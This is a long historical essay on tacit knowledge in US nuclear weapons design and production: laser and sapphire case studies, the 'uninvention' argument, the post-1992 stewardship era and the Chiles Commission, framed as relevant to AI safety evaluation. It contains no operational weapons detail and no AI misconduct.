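# Loss of tacit nuclear weapons know-how, the relearning of FOGBANK, and what it implies for AI safety evaluation

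## Nuclear warheads, their makers, and knowledge that is not written down

A nuclear warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, carried to its target by a missile or an aircraft. The United States has built warheads since the 1940s, but much of what its scientists and craftsmen know about the work was never written down. They learned it on the job from people who could already do it. Philosophers and sociologists call such knowledge tacit. Losing it became a practical worry after 1992, when the country stopped nuclear explosive testing and the production of new warheads, because skills fade when nobody uses them. This history also bears on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, a much younger craft that people also learn largely by doing.

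Most American warheads have two stages, a primary and a secondary. In the primary, conventional explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, and start a nuclear explosion. The energy of that explosion sets off the secondary, which adds explosive power.

### The weapons complex

The Department of Defense operates the missiles and aircraft and sets the requirements for the warheads they carry. The Department of Energy makes and maintains the warheads. Since 2000 it has done this through a semi-autonomous agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose laboratories, plants and test site form the weapons complex. *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress by Amy Woolf and James Werner, lists nine main sites in seven states, which the government owns and contractors run. Eight of the sites are for warhead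 work, and the ninth is a waste repository.

| Site | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, New Mexico | Designs the nuclear package; the one site able to process plutonium and make parts from it |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Designs the nuclear package; partner and rival of Los Alamos since 1952 |
| Sandia National Laboratories, New Mexico and California | Designs the non-nuclear parts and fits the warhead to its missile or aircraft |
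| Kansas City National Security Campus, Missouri | Makes components |
| Y-12 National Security Complex, Tennessee | Makes components, dismantles retired weapons and stores uranium |
| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Produces and processes nuclear materials |
| Pantex Plant, Texas | Assembles and dismantles warheads |
| Nevada National Security Site | Held explosive tests until 1992; now runs other experiments |

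A single job can draw on all of them. For the life extension program of the W76, a submarine missile warhead that entered service in 1978, Los Alamos National Laboratory lists itself and Sandia as the design agencies and then names every other site in the table as a contributor. (A life extension program refurbishes an existing warhead type so that it can serve for decades more.)

The complex is large and now well funded. The three laboratories together employed about 34,600 people at the start of the 2020s. Spending on weapons work declined for two decades after the Cold War, then climbed steadily. The Congressional Research Service puts NNSA's request for fiscal 2026 at $30.0 billion, including $6.0 billion from a separate budget reconciliation measure.

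A designer at Los Alamos or Livermore works out how to arrange the nuclear package and predicts how it will behave. Much of this is calculation, but the designer must also judge whether to believe a computed result and whether a part slightly off its specification will still work. A machinist makes the parts from drawings, often in a material that few other machinists ever handle, and has to sense when a cut is starting to go wrong. A process chemist follows a recipe so that each batch of a material matches the last, and notices when one doesn't. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a longer list of what a weapons programme needs, including physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage large-scale construction.

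The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and thought turning the material into a bomb would be straightforward. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the laboratory's task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

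### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people have recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code, so that anyone can copy and store it. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not fully written down, or cannot. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes nearly the same definitions from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who argued in 1995 that a country that lost its tacit knowledge would have partly uninvented the bomb.

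The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the observation that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, and can ride well while holding a mistaken theory of how it works. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and only relies on its parts, which is why a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

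Polanyi thought recognition had the same structure, and one of his examples comes from the history of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold. He identified Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking.

Polanyi argued that teachers who teach people to swim or to diagnose diseases cannot put the whole skill into words. Instruction, he said, always leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by his own effort, and in closing it the pupil discovers something the teacher was unable to tell him. Medical students can learn every symptom in the textbook and still be useless at diagnosis until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi did allow that analysis helps, since motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill and trainers can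 use the results. But a learner who has mastered those movements still has to find the knack of putting them together.

Time, money and a good interviewer may be enough to preserve a skill that experts have not written down. But if they cannot write it down, the only way to preserve it is to keep people practising it. It is hard to tell which applies in a given case just by thinking about it, and the best evidence comes from watching one laboratory try to copy another.

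### Copying a laser

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new gas laser called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of all seven laboratories, and later of the five North American laboratories the technique had come from, to find out how the knowledge had spread (*The TEA Set*, Collins 1974).

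None of the scientists Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Visits were not always enough. One group built what its members thought was an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, did not know why, and gave up. The knowledge could not be passed on through a middleman either. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

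Some of the trouble was rivalry. Laboratories that called themselves open would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, a policy that one scientist described as telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The rest arose because the successful builders did not themselves know which features of their lasers mattered. Collins gave the clearest example in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram was correct but did not specify the length of the wire, so a scientist working from it would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) was too high, and the laser would not fire. A scientist who had seen a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

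Laboratories that didn't know which details mattered also wasted effort on unnecessary precision. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

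Collins studied only a few laboratories and one device, and he conceded that the case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was so new that nobody had learned the necessary skills as a student. He also did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. A French laboratory and a British government laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of their own, so reinvention was possible for groups that were already close.

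### Five categories, and a crystal that rings

A quarter of a century later, the same sociologist distinguished the different things that "tacit knowledge" had come to mean, using the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, as his case. Q measures how slowly the ringing of a struck crystal dies away, and builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists at Glasgow University finally closed the gap.

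The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration decay. Energy leaks through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and each leak makes the Q look lower than it is. The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week with them. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group measured a Q of over 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford without a Russian present.

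Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that can pass between people in such visits. *Concealed knowledge* is what an expert keeps back on purpose, or what a journal has no room to print. The quality of the vacuum in trial runs, which nobody would normally report in a paper, may be an example. The Glasgow group pumped the chamber down for two and a half hours before every measurement, while Checkhov took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final runs.

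In *mismatched salience*, the expert and the learner focus on different variables, so the expert does not think to mention something and the learner does not think to ask about it. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on long threads, like those in a full-size detector. Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, because a short pendulum is less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in the Moscow group's book shows a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a mere sketch.

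*Ostensive knowledge* is what a person can show but cannot adequately describe. For example, a Glasgow physicist had to judge how much grease to put on a thread holding a sapphire crystal. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. He judged the amount by the look of the band that the thread left on the sapphire, and no unit of measurement would have helped him explain it.

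The category that matters most for making warheads is *unrecognized knowledge*. An expert does something in a particular way without realising that it is important, and the learner picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins places the choice and handling of the thread partly in this category. The Glasgow physicists had begun with steel piano wire. Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk, which he sometimes greased by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow physicists copied him, they found that only some people's skin worked, and they began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. The capacitor lead of the TEA laser is an even better example. Polanyi had made the point earlier, in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, where he says that an apprentice absorbs rules "not explicitly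 known to the master himself".

An organisation can do very little to protect knowledge of this kind directly. A retiring expert will not mention it in even the most candid exit interview, because he does not know he has it, and complete records will not contain it. It may lie in a supplier's product or a quirk of old equipment rather than in a person, so the organisation can lose it without losing any employees. The first sign is usually that a procedure that always worked stops working. Carrigan reports that Iranian engineers had plenty of written information about centrifuges but still destroyed a number of them through a seemingly trivial lapse in assembly, which they tracked down only by trial and error. NNSA met the problem when it resumed making FOGBANK, a classified material in the W76 warhead, after a gap of years.

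The last of the five, *uncognized knowledge*, covers abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people acquire through immersion and practice without knowing how. Collins found no transfer of it between Moscow and Glasgow because both groups already shared the general culture of physics. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins later came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to a community, whose members draw on it. If that is right, rehiring a few retired experts recovers only some of what a dispersed team knew.

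The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a Q once several runs agreed. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one detail after another by tiny amounts, because he knew how hard the measurement was, even after the first success. Collins proposed that scientists routinely publish how many attempts the first success took and how many a typical one takes now. This would take only a few lines, and a later group could use it to judge whether a month of failure was normal at that stage or a sign that they were doing something wrong.

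### Why warheads depend on it so heavily

Every industry relies partly on tacit knowledge, but most come to depend on it less over time. Collins lists four ways this happens. People from different laboratories mix and reveal what one group had hidden or overlooked. The science advances until experts can explain habits they had never noticed. A skill that nobody can explain spreads through personal contact until it is common. Or someone packages the whole procedure as ready-to-use equipment. Warhead production benefits less from each of these than ordinary manufacturing does.

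Secrecy restricts the mixing. The TEA laser was classified for two years, after which its inventors gave lectures and received visitors from all over the world. One of them estimated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the following year. Warhead makers cannot share their work this way. They also have few chances to notice that a colleague at another firm does things differently and ask why, because there is no other firm.

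Production runs are small. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made around 1,000 pits a year during the Cold War. Los Alamos, which took over after Rocky Flats stopped in 1989, has rarely made more than 10 to 15 a year. At that rate, workers see few examples of what can go wrong, and manufacturers have little reason to develop turnkey equipment for one customer that orders so little.

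Trainees also can't practise on plutonium as freely as a machinist in the car industry can practise on steel. Plutonium is scarce, dangerous and under guard, and only one site in the weapons complex can process it, so practice is expensive and few people have experience with it.

These facts make it easy to understand why warhead work depends on tacit knowledge, but they don't measure how much more tacit it is than, say, making jet engines. The builder of a TEA laser knew at once whether he had succeeded because, as Collins recalled in Physics Today, the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Warhead makers lack such a direct test, which makes their dependence on tacit knowledge more dangerous. The United States has not exploded a warhead to see whether it works since September 1992. The laboratories rely instead on computer simulation, non-nuclear experiments and data from old tests,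 so they will notice a small change in how someone makes a part only if it affects something they already know to check.

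## The end of testing and the argument that the bomb could be uninvented, from 1992

On 23 September 1992, a small group of physicists and engineers from Los Alamos set off Divider, the last American nuclear test, from an underground bunker at the Nevada Test Site. Congress had voted that summer to suspend testing, and within a few months funding for underground tests had ended. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos starting in 1997, describes large experimental assemblies left hanging half finished over the desert floor. The United States extended the moratorium indefinitely in 1995, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

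Design and serial production stopped at about the same time, partly for other reasons. The military had no new warhead on order. The plants had neglected safety and pollution for years, and the resulting problems were disrupting production. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the closure of Rocky Flats left the government little choice but to stop making the W88, a submarine missile warhead, although its plans still called for thousands of new warheads. The Y-12 plant stopped processing uranium in 1994 after breaches of its safety controls, and restarted only in the late 1990s. Los Alamos cut its workforce from about 15,600 to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. One geophysicist there remembered people saying that nobody would ever be able to sell a house in the town again.

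Stockpile stewardship, the programme for keeping warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests, rescued the laboratories. By the mid-2000s it was bringing them several billion dollars a year for supercomputers, non-nuclear experiments and studies of how materials age. John Browne, then director of Los Alamos, told the Senate in 1999 that surveillance, evaluation and response had replaced the old sequence of design, test and produce. Staff inspect warheads from the stockpile, work out whether any changes matter, and repair or replace parts where they do. Every year the Secretaries of Defense and Energy must certify that the stockpile is safe and reliable, or say whether a test is necessary. Clinton also promised that the United States would be prepared to leave the treaty and test again if a warhead type critical to the arsenal developed a serious fault.

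The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, wrote that the programme originally sought to put both the bombs and their makers' knowledge into "a deep freeze at 1992 levels", ready to thaw in an emergency. A warhead can be stored, although it will age. It was much less clear what it would mean to store a designer's judgement, which until then had depended on regular tests.

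### What designers learned from a test

Livermore's main product during the Cold War was tests rather than weapons, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, because other sites manufactured the warheads once a round of tests had settled the design. McNamara describes how Los Alamos prepared and ran a test. The designers issued a specification. Their colleagues then ran preliminary experiments with conventional explosives, chose a hole in Nevada, developed instruments to record the explosion, built the device, and machined a rack to hold the device and instruments. Crews lowered the rack into the hole, filled it in and detonated the device. The work could take several years, and a complicated test could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of people, including radiochemists, miners, crane operators and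 secretaries.

No single person understood the whole job. A newcomer joined one group, learned its part from people who had done it before, and took on more responsibility with each test. Because another test was always coming, nobody's skills went unused for long.

Designers also used tests to find out how far to trust the large computer programs, called codes, that predict explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers about this for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which MacKenzie reprinted with light editing in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Codes at the time had between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics behind them was mostly well established, but designers could not calculate from first principles what a particular weapon would do, and one said that even the newest codes left out "major pieces of physics". So they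 compared each code's predictions with measurements from real explosions and adjusted the code to fit. They used a new code only after it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. They considered a prediction pretty good if it was within 25 per cent of the measured yield, the energy the explosion released.

A nuclear test was only a rough check. Most measurements gave only the sum of everything that had happened in a tiny fraction of a second, so several different models could fit the same result, and a designer might pick one that would be badly wrong in other conditions. Designers most wanted instruments inside the device, but these would have stopped it from working. No warhead type went through enough tests to calculate its reliability statistically. In McNamara's view, military planners instead trusted the designers because of their long record of designing devices that went off.

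A test did settle, usually beyond argument, whether the device had worked. In March 1953 Livermore's first device failed so badly that its tower was still standing. Staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos got there first.

Designers had lost this check once before, when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people's confidence in the codes grew during the pause, especially as senior staff left, and that some colleagues began to "lose touch with reality". Many American weapons used tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays within years. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effect of this decay on a weapon, which cast doubt on a large part of the stockpile. The case is useful evidence because the error had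 a definite cause and a test exposed it, but it is only one case, and most of the designers who described it wanted testing to continue. They did say that they now understood the particular effects they had misjudged.

After nuclear testing ended in 1992, the laboratories needed another way to decide whose opinion counted. A senior designer whom McNamara calls Robert pointed out that lawyers have bar exams and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had never needed either, since "the important people were tested by nuclear test experience". He wanted to know who would certify the current experts and, later, their replacements.

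Livermore's management had argued in the 1980s that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, one person at the laboratory, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, disagreed in public and told Congress that experienced designers could vouch for the stockpile by using their judgement and having worn-out weapons remade. Kidder may well have been right about the next decade or two, but his solution needed experienced designers, and without tests the country had no established way to train more.

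### The argument for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that some of a bomb-maker's knowledge can be uninvented, though not all of it. They were replying to the claim, common among people who think nuclear disarmament is hopeless, that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

1. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied and stored will survive anything short of social catastrophe, whereas tacit knowledge can die out with the people who have it.
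2. Nobody can restore a lost skill simply by copying, because the surviving instructions were never sufficient. A later group has to work it out again, perhaps with as much trouble as the first group had. It may not even be able to tell whether it has recovered the old skill or created a new one. (Archaeologists who have taught themselves to chip flint face this difficulty.)
3. Designing and making nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge.
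4. If design and production therefore stopped for long enough, say two generations, anyone who wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old drawings and some old hardware to hand.

According to the 1995 abstract, weapons would then be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". Complete disarmament would be one way to bring this about. A test ban could also cause some loss of know-how in countries that intended to keep their weapons, which the two sociologists called accidental uninvention.

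They spent most of their article arguing that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of the first bomb, what designers told them, and the experience of the countries that built bombs later.

### Forty-three people, then three thousand

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos. He explained the basic idea of the bomb in quantitative detail, and the physicists were already fairly sure how powerful it would be. If that kind of knowledge had been enough to build the bomb, the laboratory could have stayed small, as its founders expected. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site, that autumn, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years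 later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000.

Even the simplest design, which fired one piece of uranium into another, gave trouble. The physicists had assumed that the military could supply the gun, but no existing gun was both fast enough and light enough to go in an aircraft, so they had to design one. For implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides, they had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles and to make detonators fire at almost exactly the same moment. Their early theoretical work on implosion was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid motion who had an intuitive feel for how shock waves behave, gave them the help they needed.

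Some of this growth had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from a reactor gives off many more stray neutrons than the tiny samples it had studied before. A plutonium gun would have fizzled, so the staff had to turn to implosion, which was much harder. They had been missing an explicit fact that can be stated in a sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that other gaps might have been of the same kind, with physicists lacking explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have supplied. They thought the history suggested otherwise, but admitted that historians had not written it with this question in mind.

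### What the designers said

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. They discussed only unclassified matters, so they learned how people designed weapons but not the design of any particular weapon.

The designers often spoke of judgement, meaning a feel for what would work, which parts of a computer code to trust, and how much it mattered that a weapon was old or cold or slightly out of specification. One had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer, even one with the right physics degree, needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around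 1976, while another put the figure nearer seventy.

Designers also judged their work collectively. Younger designers took their computer results to colleagues who had been through many tests, and no design went into production without intensive review. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, heard that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that men had been in tears over how their ideas were received. A designer's reputation therefore depended on arguments with colleagues as well as on tests, and those arguments could continue after testing ended.

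The evidence about production is more concrete. Workers joined some metal parts of the W84 warhead by bonding their surfaces, after first stripping off every trace of oxide. How a worker clamped a part could change how fast the oxide came off. The makers tried several instruments, but none was as good as the human eye at spotting when the surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy. Parts also picked up small nicks and scratches. Written instructions could not cover every possible scratch, and in the late 1980s plants were sending Livermore 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a flaw mattered.

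These interviewees had a motive to stress tacit knowledge. A test ban was the main political threat to their work, and the claim that only experts with testing experience can be trusted with the bomb served their interests. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this problem themselves. They replied that neither the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computing specialists, who might have liked to say that their codes were enough, denied that tacit knowledge mattered. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of special pleading, but it leaves open how much the lost judgement would matter. Almost all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined warheads, whose primaries sit "near the cliff", meaning that a small change in conditions can make them fail to set off the secondary. Designers conceded that larger and simpler weapons are far more forgiving.

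### The later bomb programmes

If drawings were enough to build a bomb, a country that obtained them should have been able to build one faster than the Americans had. The intervals below come from dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected.

| Country | Work began | First atomic explosion | Years taken | First thermonuclear explosion | Further years | Staff from an earlier programme? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
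|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 | No | No known attempt |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 | No | No known attempt |

The Soviet team had a detailed description and diagram of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, and an official wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said his scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans, and the engineering gave them the most trouble.

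The British had an even better start, since more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory when they came home. They could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. They never found a way to stop the explosive castings shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. They also changed the design of the core twice, so the bomb they built was not the copy they had set out to make.

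Pakistan may have received the most complete instructions. American officials said that China had given it the full design of a warhead that China had already tested, but that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the implosion system. One official remarked that having a "cookbook design" doesn't mean you can bake the cake the first time.

These stories are persuasive evidence that copying is difficult, but the dates in the table are much weaker evidence. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial job, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war. Livermore is the best case for judging design alone, because it could use American stocks of material and everything Los Alamos had written down. It opened in September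 1952 and had no successful test until March 1955. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried kind of core for its first devices.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reported two other facts that count against the thesis. The first test in each overseas programme seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if success depends on a feel that designers acquire by testing. This suggests that a large and careful team can rebuild what it needs for a basic bomb through laboratory work. Also, three of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb made the step from an atomic bomb faster than the Americans had. The designers were more confident of their calculations for secondaries than for primaries, so the case for tacit knowledge is stronger for primaries.

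### Better computers and published physics

By the mid-1990s a bomb programme could buy much of what the Manhattan Project had to invent. Anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and commercial software descended from the laboratories' codes. Textbooks covered the physics, so it seemed possible that machines and books now contained most of the necessary skill.

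Iraq tried something like this from the mid-1970s. It spent heavily, searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained weapons-related computer programs, and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies. Inspectors who dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War found at least five designs, each better than the last but none finished. The Iraqis wanted a bomb small enough for a missile but doubted they could achieve a strong, even implosion with so little explosive, so they compensated with a core very close to going critical. One inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. MacKenzie and Spinardi blamed a shortage of skilled people.

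That is probably part of the explanation, but Iraq is a poor test of the point. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq never enriched enough uranium for a bomb, so it would not have had one in 1991 even with excellent designers. The case does show that buying equipment does not remove the need for skill, but not how much skill is still needed. Computers have also improved enormously since then.

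MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that reinventing the bomb would be easier than inventing it. Anyone who tries will know that it can be done, and roughly how, and will save the years that the pioneers spent on doubts and dead ends. Some of the skills also exist elsewhere: reactor engineers understand how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, and makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape an explosion. A group that wanted only a crude device might avoid much of the difficulty, and in an article for The Independent they added that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone with stolen material could build a bomb around a pair of kitchen mixing bowls, though nobody is known to have tried. He later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that the chemistry and casting would be unlikely to go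 smoothly without experienced people.

These concessions make the thesis narrower than its title suggests. A state that gave up nuclear weapons for two generations could probably build a simple bomb again after several years of hard work. Relearning how to build the compact warheads that make up the American stockpile would be much harder, and confirming without a test that they worked would be harder still.

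### How the skills fared after 1992

McNamara responded directly to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Almost fifteen years into the moratorium, many of the most experienced designers had left, but she found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". The laboratories were recruiting, and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent. She thought the two sociologists had paid too much attention to individuals' knowledge and too little to the community that gives them a reason to acquire it. She argued that as long as a laboratory has a mission its members believe in, newcomers will learn from experienced colleagues and then develop their own methods. One young designer of secondaries, who worked beside two respected veterans, told her that there was "a lore to doing things" and that he was learning it.

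She was therefore sceptical of efforts to save knowledge by archiving it. A memo written to prepare for a test made sense to the people working on that test, but it becomes harder to understand once nobody does such work. One retiree she watched was annotating data from a 1980s test because a reader without test experience would not know what might have distorted the data. People still talk about knowledge as something to be stored, however. In the spring 2026 issue of a magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the head of its weapons research services wrote that success depends on "how effectively we collect, share, and apply what we know".

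Around 2000 the laboratories began to estimate systematically how large a margin a warhead has before it fails, and how uncertain that estimate is. This required designers to spell out some of what used to be hunches. NNSA also proposed a replacement warhead with very wide margins, on the principle that it should build what it could certify. The wider margins would have made the stockpile less dependent on experienced judgement.

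McNamara's observations are good evidence that the community of weapons designers survived, but they don't refute the uninvention thesis. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about a break of perhaps two generations with no successors in training, whereas McNamara described fourteen years in which the government paid generously to train them. Money, recruits and public confidence are also weak evidence that the designers' judgements were correct, since confidence was high during the 1958 moratorium too.

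Ritchie summarises another account of these years, in which Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe stewardship as "sociotechnical repair". The laboratories mended buildings and equipment, reorganised how they produced knowledge around simulation, and persuaded people that looking after old weapons was worthwhile. Sims and Henke stress how much effort it took just to keep the warheads as they were. On this view, skill needs continual maintenance, and the important question is whether somebody keeps paying for it. Not everyone was persuaded that the work was worthwhile. Several of the people Gusterson interviewed at Livermore found stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara found little of this attitude among designers at Los Alamos, so the mood may have varied between laboratories or over time.

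The people who ran the tests fared much worse than the designers. In 2000 the average age of technical staff in the Los Alamos division that had measured the explosions was 49, and most members of one of its groups had retired within four years. This happened even though Clinton had instructed the Department of Energy in 1993 to remain able to test within two to three years, and the test site held exercises and kept a list of retirees to call on. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, in a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that Ritchie cites, concluded that the country would struggle to meet that deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

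This loss of testing know-how is the closest thing to uninvention that the United States has experienced, and it happened inside a well-funded weapons complex that had orders to prevent it. Designers still had warheads to assess every day, while test crews could only rehearse. In 2017 the Department of Energy estimated that it could still carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some of the usual procedures. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and a test to develop a new capability would take five. The country had largely kept its ability to set off a bomb underground, but its ability to learn much from the explosion had decayed.

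### A danger to deterrence, or a help to disarmament

The fading of these skills is alarming for anyone who relies on nuclear deterrence. A Los Alamos policy analyst wrote in 1987 that deterrence depends on leaders' certainty that the weapons will work, which comes entirely from scientists' assurances. In 1993 the laboratory gathered 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss its future. Their main fear was overconfidence. One said that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs or those that somebody in Washington wanted. The same speaker said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons at all. The published record shows no objection from the others. Clinton administration critics in Congress and Washington policy circles called the general decline "erosion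 by design" and "structural disarmament".

Ritchie uses the same history to argue that disarmament could last. He treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that takes constant effort to hold together. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, when a country stops using a technology but keeps everything it needs to resume, and strong decline, when those things have decayed or their users have forgotten them. In his reading, the American complex was drifting from weak towards strong decline in the 1990s until the government stepped in. He doubts that governments that disarm could keep a dormant capability in reserve for long, as they sometimes propose, because the United States could not keep its test crews ready even while it had thousands of warheads to maintain.

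The inference is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence. The American government wanted to keep its arsenal and spent its money on the skills it needed most, so it may have neglected the test site more because testing was a low priority than because the skills were impossible to preserve. A disarmed state that feared its neighbours might take more care to keep its experts. Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no long-established nuclear power has ever disarmed, and he accepts that a state that put rearming above everything else would probably succeed.

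Lost skill would therefore delay rearmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared it to friction, which slows things down and can steady an otherwise unstable situation. If a former nuclear power needed years of casting trials and explosive experiments to get its weapons back, and especially if it also had to produce new plutonium or uranium, foreign intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing before it finished. The United States had watched South Africa's programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and secret.

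## The Chiles Commission and its warnings about the workforce, 1997–2008

The United States had no plan to disarm, and Congress did not want the country to lose its weapons skills through neglect. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1997, which it amended a year later, Congress created the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles. It was to write a plan for recruiting and keeping the scientists, engineers and technicians the Department of Energy needed to look after the stockpile over the long term without underground tests.

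The commission had seven members besides Chiles. Roland Herbst had run nuclear design at Livermore, and Robert Barker was an assistant to the laboratory's director. Sidney Drell was a physicist from Stanford. Henry Kendall, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned against the arms race for years. The others were a retired Air Force general, a lawyer and a university president. All the members agreed on the recommendations, which therefore represented more than the laboratories' own view of what they needed.

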